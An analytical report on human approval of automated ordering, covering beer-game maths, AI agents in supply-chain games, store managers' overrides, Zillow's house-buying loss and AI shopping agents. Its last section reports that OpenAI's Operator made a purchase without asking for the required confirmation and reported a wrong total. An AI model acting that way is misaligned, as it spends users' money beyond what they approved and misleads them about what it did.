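With a five-week average, suppose that an approval step adds one week and raises L from 2 to 3.

| Minimum ratio of order variance to demand variance | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| Three stages, each forecasting from the orders it receives | 9.5 | 24.9 |
| Three stages, all forecasting from customer demand | 6.3 | 11.1 |

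The middle row is the one-stage ratio cubed, because each stage treats the previous stage's swings as real demand. The standard deviation of the third stage's orders is about three times that of customer demand without the extra week, and five times with it. Sharing customer demand data reduces the swings considerably, but a chain that shares data and has the extra week at every stage still has larger swings than a chain with neither.

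The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Demand varies around a constant average, and one week's demand says nothing about the next.
- The lead time is fixed, and the software knows it.
- Customers wait for goods that are out of stock.
- The company can return unwanted stock for free, so an order can be negative.

The first assumption, that average demand never changes, probably matters most. If it holds, every forecast revision is a response to noise, and the company would do best to keep its target fixed. Its orders would then exactly match sales, with no bullwhip effect. But if demand has really risen, a larger order is the right response. The free-return assumption is less realistic, though simulations that Chen and colleagues describe suggest it makes little difference.

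The calculation also assumes that every order waits for approval. If only the largest orders need approval, the lead time varies, which the formula doesn't cover. The effect would depend partly on whether planners raise the target for all orders to allow for a possible wait. If they do, even orders that nobody reviews become more sensitive to the forecast.

A company can offset the extra week by averaging over more weeks of data. The ratio depends only on L/p, so raising p from 5 to 7.5 weeks would keep it at 2.12 when L rises to 3. However, the company would then respond more slowly to real changes in demand.

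### Cutting an order or only holding it

The product described at the start normally sells 1,000 units a week and has a target of six weeks' demand. A single customer raises sales to 1,200 for one week, and the software generates an order request for 2,400 units. The table shows the orders that reach the supplier if sales then return to normal.

| What happens to the request for 2,400 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
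|---|---|---|---|
| It goes out without review | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |
| A reviewer halves it straight away | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A reviewer approves it unchanged a week later | 0 | 2,400 | 800 |
| The same, but the software ignores the waiting order | 0 | 4,600 | 0 |

Halving the order removes nearly all of the swing. If the higher sales had continued, the software would have generated another order for 2,400 the next week, so the cut would only have postponed 1,200 units by a week. A cautious cut therefore does little harm when the company has plenty of stock, but a lot if a week's delay would leave it with nothing to sell.

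Approving the order unchanged a week later delays the swing in orders to the supplier but doesn't reduce it. The last row shows the beer game mistake occurring in software. A request waiting for approval isn't yet an order, so the software may leave it out when it calculates what is on its way. It then requests another 2,200 units, and if both requests go through, the company has 2,400 more than it needs. Any firm that adds an approval step should check that its software counts requests awaiting approval.

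A reviewer who delays corrections but also shrinks them can make ordering either more stable or less stable. If the reviewer lets through a share s of each correction and adds D days to the delay T, kT in the delay equation becomes s·k·(T + D). Ordering becomes more stable only if s is less than T/(T + D). If review lengthens the delay from two days to three, the reviewer must cut corrections by more than a third to make ordering more stable.

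The variance formula gives the same threshold if the reviewer lets through a share s of each change in the target. If review raises L from 2 to 3, s must be below two-thirds for orders to vary less than they would without review. At s = 0.5, the one-stage ratio is 1.78, compared with 2.12 without review and 2.92 with a reviewer who changes nothing. These calculations assume that the reviewer shrinks every correction by the same proportion. A good reviewer would cut only the mistaken ones, but the behavior of Sterman's players gives little reason to assume that people can easily tell which those are.

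It is usually better to shorten the delay as well. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of beer game experiments, suggests reducing ordering and shipping delays and sharing stock and sales data. Reviewing a few unusual orders the same day is compatible with that advice, but holding every order for a weekly approval meeting lengthens the ordering delay.

### Language models play the game

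*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi et al., 2026) replaced the four players with AI agents and compared them with student teams at Georgia Tech. In 20-week games, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. The best AI setup, a small Qwen model with shared demand data and a spending limit, averaged $652, about 80% less.

The students' average cost makes most teams look worse than they were. Four of the 11 teams had costs above $4,700, while the median was $1,735. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 without extra help, a third below the students' average, but seven of the 11 teams did better. The Qwen result is more impressive, since only one team beat the model's average of $728 without help. (The model is named Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results, so it is unclear which one produced that figure.) Long and colleagues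 also left out a student team with costs of $208,920, which greatly lowered the students' average.

Average costs hide large differences between runs. The researchers repeated a 25-week game 30 times with identical demand and instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
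| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for the way these differences grow over time and up the supply chain. It appeared even when customers ordered exactly 4 cases every week. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a small difference in the retailer's order changes what the wholesaler sees, then what the distributor sees, and so on. A company that tested its agents once could easily get a good run and approve a system that later performs badly.

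Orders still varied widely between runs when the researchers took the model's most common answer from 10 attempts, and then from 100. They think the model has a poor ordering policy, which includes overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting goods on the way. If so, a second copy of the model would be a weak reviewer because it could make the same mistakes, much as three people at Citibank approved the Revlon payment under the same misunderstanding.

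A spending limit worked better. It capped each agent's total spending over the game at twice total customer demand and blocked any order above the remaining budget. For Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game, average costs fell by 22%, the highest cost fell by 45%, and the relative spread between runs fell from 26% to 12%. The limit reduces excessive orders without adding delay. However, the researchers set it using total demand, which a real company does not know in advance, and a limit based on last year's sales could block a sensible response to a real increase in demand.

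Training the model on simulated games helped even more when the training used experience from all four stages. Average costs fell to $952, and the worst run cost $1,353. Training a separate model for each stage on only that stage's costs gave worse results than no training. That should worry companies that judge each purchasing agent or human reviewer only by their own department's stock costs.

No person approved or changed the agents' orders in these experiments. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) comes closer to the question by scoring agents' autonomy in a modified beer game, but that score does not measure how well a human reviewer performs.

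Long and colleagues' mathematical model at least suggests what approval without changes would do. In it, each agent adds some randomness to its target, and the stages above amplify it. The amplification at each stage is at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

where θ is the number of periods of demand that the target covers and λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. With λ = 0.2, one extra period of delay raises θ from 2 to 3 and Γ from about 1.98 to 2.6. The minimum variance that the agents' randomness causes in the factory's orders then nearly doubles. A reviewer would have to remove about half of that variance just to offset the wait.

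It is uncertain whether people could do that. A reviewer might recognise an absurd order of several hundred cases, but a spending limit can stop such an order immediately. To judge less extreme orders, the reviewer needs to know how much is already on its way, which most people in Sterman's experiment neglected. An approval screen could show that figure beside the proposed order, although telling agents about goods on the way often made the bullwhip effect worse in Long and colleagues' tests. Beer game players also have no information about their customers that the software lacks, so field evidence on shop staff who change automated orders is a better guide to what human knowledge can add.

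## Store orders: when people improve on the software

In many retail chains, software proposes each store's orders, and an employee can change them before they go to the warehouse. Field studies of these changes show that people sometimes improve on the software, usually because they know or care about something it leaves out. People also make many changes that lose money.

Automatic replenishment starts with a forecast. Suppose a shop expects to sell 12 cartons of juice a day and needs enough to last three days. The software adds 9 cartons in case sales exceed the forecast, which gives a target of 45. If the shop has 14 cartons and another 10 are on their way, it needs 21 more. Juice comes in cases of 12, so the software proposes two cases. The manager can then accept the proposal, change the quantity or postpone the order.

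In broad terms, head office at the Liquor Control Board of Ontario (LCBO), a government-owned retailer in Canada, sends each store a suggested quantity for every product each day, and the store manager decides what to order. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2022) reports that the suggestions are based on the previous week's sales, so the manager has more recent information than the software uses.

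### Supermarket orders moved to quieter days

Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets in one chain. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. They seem to have been accounting for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that come from having more on the shelf, both of which the software left out.

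A change like this can look like a mistake if the firm counts only the cost of holding stock. A manager who brings forward 300 cases of tinned food by three days, at a holding cost of 2 cents per case per day, costs the firm an extra $18. But if the store then avoids five hours of overtime at $20 an hour, it saves $100.

The study didn't randomly assign any orders to the software, so the evidence that managers improved on it is indirect. It comes from the kinds of products whose orders they changed, such as those with large cases relative to daily sales. The researchers also built a rule based on the managers' behaviour. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. So the managers' knowledge was useful, but they didn't need to keep applying it to every order themselves.

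### Car parts the software wanted to remove

The best field evidence on profit comes from an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied products that a software tool had recommended removing from stores. For each product, the company followed the tool in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and its merchants' decision in the rest. Random assignment matters because merchants might override the tool in unusually difficult cases, which would make a simple comparison unfair to them.

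Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still increasing, but lowered it for mature and declining products. In most of Kesavan and Kushwaha's estimates, the gain per store on a growth product was two and a half to four times the loss on a mature or declining one, so the overall loss implies that growth products were a fairly small minority.

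A likely reason is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a product whose market is still developing, while a merchant may know why demand is rising. Merchants have less to add for a part that has sold steadily for years. The company could keep most of the benefit by letting merchants override the tool only for growth products.

This experiment tested decisions about whether to keep a product, not how much of it to order. A merchant who is good at spotting a promising part may be no better than the software at deciding whether to order 20 units or 30.

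### Large, small and upward changes

Staff can also change an order by adjusting the demand forecast behind it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of them, staff adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

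*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. The companies were three manufacturers and a retailer. The table shows how often staff at least moved the forecast in the right direction. "Small" adjustments are those below the median and "large" ones are those above it, with size measured as a percentage of the software's forecast.

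| Adjustment | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small cut | 63% | 77% |
| Large cut | 79% | 82% |

Banning small adjustments can make forecasts worse. Fildes and colleagues tested such a ban by removing the smallest half of adjustments from data they had held back. The average error on the manufacturers' downward adjustments rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many small cuts had been in the right direction but had not gone far enough. The ban also left the most damaging upward adjustments in place.

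In the same data, the manufacturers' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32.3% to 42.5%, but the median error hardly changed. A few very bad increases caused most of the rise in the average. Limiting extreme increases therefore looks more promising than banning small changes.

The retailer's results are harder to interpret because its staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. Someone who expects to sell 100 units but wants 130 on the shelf might enter 130 as the forecast. The forecast is then wrong, although 130 may be a sensible amount to stock.

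### Fresh information against extra stock

Aguirregabiria and Guiton measured both sides of this trade-off at the LCBO, using daily records from 634 stores between October 2011 and October 2013. They inferred how costly each manager seemed to consider empty shelves, stored goods and new orders, then used a model to estimate what would happen if head office decided what to order using its week-old data.

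Central ordering would raise annual profit by only 0.4%, or about $6.8 million. Head office would lose the benefit of the managers' fresh information, but savings on storage and ordering would slightly outweigh that loss. The effect varied widely by store, from a 3.5% drop in profit at the 10th percentile to a 3.3% rise at the 90th.

These are predictions from a model, not results from stores that changed systems. They also depend on the one-week delay. If head office received sales data overnight, managers would lose much of their information advantage, although they would still know about a street festival or a broken fridge. A firm in this position should probably fix the data delay before deciding how much authority to give its managers.

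### When a person and software beat either alone

Some firms may do better without people changing orders at all. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a field experiment in which an algorithm ran out of stock less often than human buyers while holding less inventory. This is a strong result for the algorithm, because human buyers can usually reduce stockouts only by holding more inventory. But the experiment compared software with people, whereas a store with a human checkpoint uses both together.

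*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone but did worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. For tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, the gap was 0.27 standard deviations.

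The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but was 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

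Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That fits the car parts experiment, where merchants helped with growth products and did harm with others. A firm should therefore compare people and software separately for each type of product, since an overall average could hide the products where people help.

The experiments varied widely, and few resembled a store manager's job. They also date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most work on AI agents. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that is closer to store ordering. In a classroom, 69 participants played an inventory game built on real demand data for three products. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

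| Who decides the order | Score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's proposal | 0.466 |
| A language model that sees the formula's proposal | 0.482 |
| The same model, with a person's advice every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who sees both proposals and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

People improved the results when they made the final decision, whether they worked with the formula or the model. Giving the model occasional advice did not help. One of the clearest examples was a game where some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting the lost goods as on their way, so it ordered too little, and the model didn't always detect the loss. Players in the beer game tend to make the opposite mistake, forgetting goods that are still coming.

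The formula was deliberately simple, though. It gave old and recent sales the same weight and did not account for seasons, so better software could probably match some of the improvement people made. Participants also had to consider only one product at a time. The average LCBO store stocks 2,029 products, and a manager who spent one minute on each would need almost 34 hours.

### Choosing which orders to review

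Planners change 3.5% of the software's order proposals, according to slides by Imdahl, so a planner who must look at everything reviews about 29 proposals for each one they change. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, suggest predicting which proposals a planner would change and automating the rest. This could save a lot of time, but a planner who often makes bad changes would keep receiving the orders they are likely to make worse. It would be better to predict which reviews would add profit.

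A firm can choose which orders to review by how much the software's proposal differs from the product's usual order. It can't use the size of the reviewer's change, because it doesn't know that until after the review. In the hypothetical example below, a chain has staff review all 10,000 of its weekly orders for a trial period. Each review takes four minutes and costs $2. The average gain includes orders that the reviewer leaves unchanged.

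| Difference from usual order | Orders per week | Average gain per review | Weekly gain from reviewing this group and all larger ones | The same, after reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6,000 | −$0.50 | $4,400 | −$15,600 |
| 10–25% | 2,500 | $0.40 | $7,400 | −$600 |
| 25–50% | 1,000 | $1.50 | $6,400 | $3,400 |
| 50–100% | 400 | $6 | $4,900 | $3,900 |
| Over 100% | 100 | $25 | $2,500 | $2,300 |

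If reviewers' time were free, the best cut-off would be 10%. Once the chain pays for that time, the best cut-off is 50%, which leaves 500 orders and about 33 hours of work a week. The chain should lower the cut-off only while the next group gains more than $2 per review. (The example assumes that staff finish before the day's order deadline. Otherwise the chain must also subtract the cost of delay, as in the break-even test.)

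Whether an order is larger or smaller than usual could also matter, because an unusually large proposal gives the reviewer a chance to cut, and cuts were the more reliable changes in the forecasting study. Suppose half the orders in the 25–50% group are larger than usual and gain $3.50 per review, while the other half lose $0.50. Reviewing only the larger ones would add $750 a week, for a total of $4,650.

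The gains from review are hard to measure. When a reviewer wants to change an order, the chain could randomly choose whether to send the changed order or the software's original, and then compare profits. The comparison would have to run for weeks, because a few orders can dominate the average. If the gain from a review in the top group has a standard deviation of $150, one week of 100 reviews gives an average with a standard error of $15, even if the chain could observe each gain directly. After nine weeks the standard error would be $5. The chain should also keep reviewing a small random sample of ordinary orders, or it won't notice if the software starts getting those wrong.

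### Why people change orders

Managers may override the software because they have private information, fear empty shelves, or don't trust it. Knowing which orders they change isn't enough to tell which reason applies. *Human-machine interaction in order decisions*, which covers about 180,000 orders at an equipment manufacturer, links planners' changes to features such as variable demand, lead time and uncertain supply. Any of the three reasons could lead a planner to intervene in uncertain conditions.

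A firm can check for private information by comparing each change with what customers later bought. Let F be the software's forecast, M the manager's and Y actual demand. The firm fits

Y − F = a + b(M − F)

If a is close to zero, b is the share of the managers' change that is right. Suppose managers raise forecasts from 100 to 140 units and demand averages 110. Then b is 0.25, so the managers know something but overreact to it. The original forecast is 10 units below average demand, while the managers' forecast is 30 units above it. A change brings the forecast closer to average demand only if b is above 0.5.

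Even a manager with a low b can be useful if the software treats the manager's changes as evidence. In this example, it would apply a quarter of each change and forecast 110. Fildes and colleagues tested a similar model, which reweighted the software's forecast and the staff's adjustment. For the retailer's upward adjustments, the average error in the held-back data fell from 47.7% to 27.4%, slightly below the software's 30.3%.

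If a shop sells its last carton at noon, the day's sales understate demand, and a manager who was right to want more cartons may seem to have been wrong. The firm therefore needs to record when shelves become empty. It should also compare weekly totals and handling costs, or it will miss the benefit of moving an order to a quieter day.

Managers who fear empty shelves should mostly raise orders, across many products and with little relation to later demand. They should do this more after a product runs out, or when a bonus depends on keeping shelves full. These increases aren't necessarily wrong, since the software's safety stock may be too low, but the LCBO results suggest that some managers order too much. In the model, removing managers' individual views of costs cut stock relative to sales by 22% and barely changed how often products ran out. But those views may also reflect real knowledge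 of a store.

If managers distrust the software, they would probably change more orders after it makes a visible mistake, including orders for unrelated products. A bad ice cream forecast is no reason to change a battery order, so if managers changed more battery orders the following week, that would be good evidence of distrust. Changes made out of distrust could raise or lower orders, and they should become less common if the firm installs better software and managers notice the improvement.

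Distrust of the software can be reasonable. At the retailer in the forecasting study, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than the software's forecast. Yet staff there adjusted only 8% to 14% of forecasts, compared with 61% to 92% at the manufacturers, so the quality of the software can't be the only reason people intervene. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) still thought the four companies overused adjustments.

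Asking managers for a reason would help if the firm records it at the time. Three of the four companies had software with a notes feature, but staff used it so erratically that they couldn't explain past adjustments to the researchers from their notes. Fildes and colleagues recommend a standard list of reasons. Managers may pick whichever reason sounds most respectable, so the firm should check their answers against results. If "local event" changes have a b of 0.8 in one store and zero in another, the second manager may be using the label to justify extra stock, or may be bad at judging local events.

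## Zillow in 2021: buying houses with less human correction

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell, at prices that depended heavily on software. Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, and write down its houses by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Former employees say the company had been adding money to offers automatically, and that its pricing analysts could not remove the additions. People had decided to raise the offers, however, so the case is not clear evidence for more human review.

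### How Zillow priced a house

Investors who sued Zillow describe the usual process in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022):

1. Software estimated the current value of the house. Zillow calls this estimate a Zestimate.
2. Analysts adjusted the figure, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow then made an initial offer equal to the expected resale price.
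3. If the owner was interested, an inspector listed the necessary repairs. Zillow subtracted their cost and made a final offer.
4. An owner who accepted could complete the sale in as little as seven days or as many as 90. Zillow then repaired the house and put it up for sale.

In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some areas, so analysts presumably had no part in those offers.

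Zillow planned to earn money from fees, not from reselling houses at a higher price. Its finance chief told investors that it aimed to keep the average result within 2% of breaking even.

### The push to buy more houses

In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow made an average of 5.5% on each house before interest, but it bought fewer houses than planned. The company told investors in May that it was refining its models to keep up with rising prices. In June it launched a Zestimate that reacted faster to the market. In its August letter to shareholders, Zillow said better pricing models and automation had helped it buy a record number of houses.

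Employees gave reporters a different explanation. Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that Zillow had started Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up with its largest rival, Opendoor. Zillow automatically raised offers above the prices that analysts had suggested, through several additions, one of which could be as much as 7%.

The complaint also cites anonymous former employees. An analyst said he could change other values in his pricing spreadsheet but not the amount added to his valuation. He once valued a house at $800,000 and saw another $75,000 added. He said the additions applied to about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September. A data scientist said the increase averaged 7% to 8% between May and July.

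No court has decided whether the investors' allegations are true. The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) shows that the court declined on 5 October 2026 to review a ruling that lets investors sue as a group. Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) gives a trial date of 13 September 2027. Zillow seems to accept that some additions existed. An appeals court opinion attached to its *Application for Extension of Time* (2026) records Zillow's argument that it "never revealed the use of manual overlays" before 9 November 2021. That argument makes little sense if there were no overlays, but it doesn't confirm their size or purpose.

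The number of purchases isn't in dispute. The table combines company figures quoted in the complaint with press reports from Michigan Public (2021) and RISMedia (2021). The second-quarter sales figure is calculated from the other numbers.

| Quarter of 2021 | Houses bought | Houses sold | Houses owned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| Second | 3,805 | about 2,085 | 3,142 |
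| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,800 |

On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new contracts and blamed a backlog of repairs. Two weeks later it closed its house-buying business. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to buy, and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. Michigan Public put the workforce at more than 6,400 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put it at roughly 8,000, so the cut would be about 1,600 to 2,000 people.

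### What caused the loss?

Based on its revenue from house sales, Zillow sold houses for an average of about $387,000 in the third quarter. If the houses it bought that quarter cost about the same, the $304 million write-down was around 8% of what it paid, or $31,400 per house.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company had been "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices", according to Mind Matters (2021). But a former renovation manager quoted in the complaint said managers in his region described the overpayment as intentional. Both could be partly right, since managers may have raised offers on purpose while expecting prices to rise enough to cover the increase. The former analyst believed the additions reflected where Zillow's machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, though he couldn't give a specific basis for this.

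Some increase was reasonable, since Zillow was earning far more per house than it intended. Subtracting 7% to 8% from a 5.5% profit gives a loss of about 1.5% to 2.5%, close to the edge of the company's target range. The figures use different accounting, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the increase alone doesn't explain an 8% write-down.

Zillow may have corrected twice for offers that had fallen behind the market, once with a new Zestimate that was supposed to follow rising prices more closely and again with the additions to its offers. Players in the beer game make a similar mistake when they order more beer before their last order has arrived.

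Sellers' choices probably made the overpayment worse. As a GeekWire commentary points out, owners tend to reject offers that are too low and accept those that are too high. They also know more about their house than the buyer does. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Suppose three houses are each worth $400,000, and the software offers $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. The offers are right on average, but if owners accept only offers of at least $400,000, Zillow buys two houses and overpays by $20,000 in total. If it then adds $20,000 to every offer, it buys all three and overpays by $60,000, three times as much.

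Testing software on past sales can miss adverse selection, because the test includes houses whose owners would have refused the offer. Zillow's chief analytics officer said in February 2021 that when owners declined an offer and sold elsewhere, the price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. That suggests the software was generally accurate, but it leaves out the houses Zillow bought. Adverse selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because it must also have existed in early 2021, when Zillow was making too much money.

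The housing market may account for much of the rest. Zillow blamed the unpredictability of prices, and an economist quoted in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* said "COVID broke our models". Zillow could lose money even while prices rose, if they rose more slowly than its software forecast. If the forecast was for a house to gain 1.5% a month for four months but it gained only 0.5% a month, it would sell for about 4% less than forecast.

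Rivals' results could help separate the effect of the market from the effect of Zillow's decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported that two rivals had record revenue in the third quarter but made net losses. A net loss can come from spending on growth, so these results don't show whether the rivals had overpaid for houses too. Their gain or loss on houses bought in the same months and cities as Zillow's would be a much better comparison.

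The repair backlog looks too small to explain most of the write-down. According to former employees, Zillow cut what it paid contractors, and many then refused its jobs. Business Insider, quoted in the complaint, put the cost of holding a house at about $225 a day. At that rate, holding costs would take about 140 days to reach $31,400, but houses bought in the third quarter had been on Zillow's books for at most 92 days when the quarter ended. The backlog does help explain why revenue fell short of the company's forecast, and longer waits also left Zillow more exposed to price changes.

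### Would more reviewers have helped?

The former analyst's account suggests that reviewers noticed the problem. When he looked back at houses that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days, he always concluded that they would have sold at his price and that the amount added to it was to blame. Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, so he had a reason to blame the additions. But Parker and Putzier also reported that other staff complained about prices in meetings and on the company's messaging system.

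If analysts could not remove the additions, the share of wrong offers they stopped (h in the break-even test) was close to zero, and hiring more analysts would have changed little. Managers could have lowered the offers, but they wanted more purchases.

Giving analysts back their power over the final price would probably have reduced the loss. Analysts can also notice things the software misses, such as an awkward layout. However, they were already adjusting prices in early 2021, when Zillow's offers were too low for a fast-rising market. They may have judged individual houses well even if they were no better than the software at predicting the whole market four months ahead.

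### A 2% error over thousands of purchases

Suppose Zillow overpays by an average of 2% for houses worth $400,000, or $8,000 per house. A reviewer who compares each house with recent sales nearby can typically value it only to within about 6%, or $24,000. An offer of $408,000 therefore looks reasonable, and the reviewer could approve thousands like it without making an obvious mistake.

The bias becomes visible when someone averages the results. If the errors on different houses are independent, the typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of houses.

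| Houses resold | Total overpayment | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | 6% |
| 100 | $800,000 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | $8 million | 0.2% |
| 9,680 | $77 million | 0.06% |

After 100 resales, an average overpayment of 2% is more than three times the typical error in the average, so it is unlikely to be chance. As with Knight Capital's orders, the problem is visible in the total but hard to see in individual purchases. In practice the errors aren't fully independent, because a slowdown affects every house at once. The average would then reflect the slowdown as well as the bias, but a slowdown is also a good reason to stop buying.

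A cap on purchases, by contrast, limits the damage without detecting the bias. In this example, a cap of 3,000 houses a quarter would have kept the overpayment to $24 million. A cap on unsold houses would also have responded to the backlog. At its average pace for the quarter, Zillow would have reached a cap of 5,000 unsold houses around the end of July, or somewhat later if purchases were speeding up. Someone senior would then have seen the total and had to decide whether to continue.

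Such a cap has to include houses under contract. RISMedia reports that Zillow had about 8,200 houses under contract when it closed the business, on top of the 9,800 it owned. Nearly half of the expected write-downs and losses came from the fourth quarter, even though Zillow had stopped signing contracts in mid-October.

### Finding the problem early enough

Checking resale profits would have worked eventually but would have been misleading at first. On 5 August Zillow reported an average profit of about 5.8% on houses sold in the second quarter. It had probably bought most of those houses before the largest additions began, so a manager relying on that figure might have raised offers further.

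Zillow could have checked its offers sooner by comparing them, in their final form, with its analysts' valuations on the day it made them, and by watching how many owners accepted. Inman (2021) quotes a southern California employee who told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. Donnelly, a blogger, says only about 10% accepted before the push. The two figures probably measure different things, so they don't show a sevenfold rise. But a sudden increase in acceptance within one city would have been a useful warning that offers were too high.

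Asking prices were another early sign, and outsiders could see them. On 4 October, analysts at RBC inferred from price cuts in Phoenix that Zillow had overpaid. A month later, KeyBanc found that Zillow had priced 66% of its houses below what it paid for them. Fortune (2021) reported that a Bank of America check of more than 300 listings also suggested overpayment. In Austin, the prices Zillow paid implied rises of 27% a year since the houses last sold, compared with a five-year average of 6% for the area. The Austin comparison is weaker evidence because prices there had risen unusually fast during the pandemic.

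Zillow had time to review individual houses. It already had to wait for an inspection between its initial and final offers, and it could have obtained a second valuation in the meantime. If a valuation cost $50 and prevented an $8,000 overpayment on one house in 100, it would save an average of $80 for every $50 spent.

Waiting to review the totals was far more expensive. Zillow bought an average of about 745 houses a week in the third quarter. With a write-down of $31,400 per house, each week of purchases added about $23 million to the total, so a quarterly review would have been much too slow.

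## AI agents that buy: who approves the purchase

Inspections gave Zillow time to check a price before making a final offer. An AI agent that shops online can choose a product and pay for it within minutes. The person paying can require their approval for each purchase, or can sign limits in advance and let the agent buy within them.

As of June 2026, most people still completed the purchase themselves. Breeden said that month that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, though technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the purchase itself. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists several products for automated purchasing that launched in March and April 2026, including ones from Visa, Stripe and American Express. The launches show that payment companies expect agents to buy things, but not how many customers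 allow it.

Firms could delegate payments as well as shopping to AI agents. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, an article by the UK law firm Ashfords, gives the example of an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. A person would approve the order but might never see the payment.

Some widely available agents still ask for approval before they pay. AARP, a US organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT's agent asks for permission before making a purchase and refuses to make bank transfers. An early version of the agent had a similar rule but broke it.

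### Eggs for $31.43

In early 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its own. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, as he describes in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025). He logged in to grocery delivery services so that it could search them, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

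Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It moved to Instacart, another delivery service, and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip and fees for delivery, priority, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43. Fowler had walked away from his computer and learned of the purchase from his credit card app. OpenAI told him that Operator should have asked for confirmation and had fallen short of its safeguards.

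Operator also reported the wrong total, $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees. If it had asked Fowler to approve the purchase, he would have based his decision on the wrong price. A confirmation screen should therefore get the price directly from the shop rather than from the agent's reading of the page.

### How much protection a confirmation gives

OpenAI had measured both Operator's mistakes and how often it asked users before acting. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company tested a version without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were potentially severe or hard to undo, including ordering the wrong food item.

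OpenAI trained Operator to ask users for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, on average. If that rate applied independently to each purchase, someone who made ten purchases through Operator would have a 57% chance of at least one going through without their confirmation.

The company also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, the reduction can be at most about 92%, so the estimate seems to hold only if users catch nearly every mistake they see. If users caught 60%, the reduction would be about 55%. The comparison is rough because the 90% and 92% figures come from different tests, but 90% looks optimistic for a user who is busy with something else.

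Asking the user to confirm is still worthwhile for many small purchases. Suppose 5% of orders are wrong, each wrong order costs $10, and the user stops 60% of them when asked. A confirmation saves an average of 30 cents. If it takes 15 seconds and the user values their time at $20 an hour, it costs about 8 cents. The calculation changes for something like concert tickets, which could sell out before the user answers.

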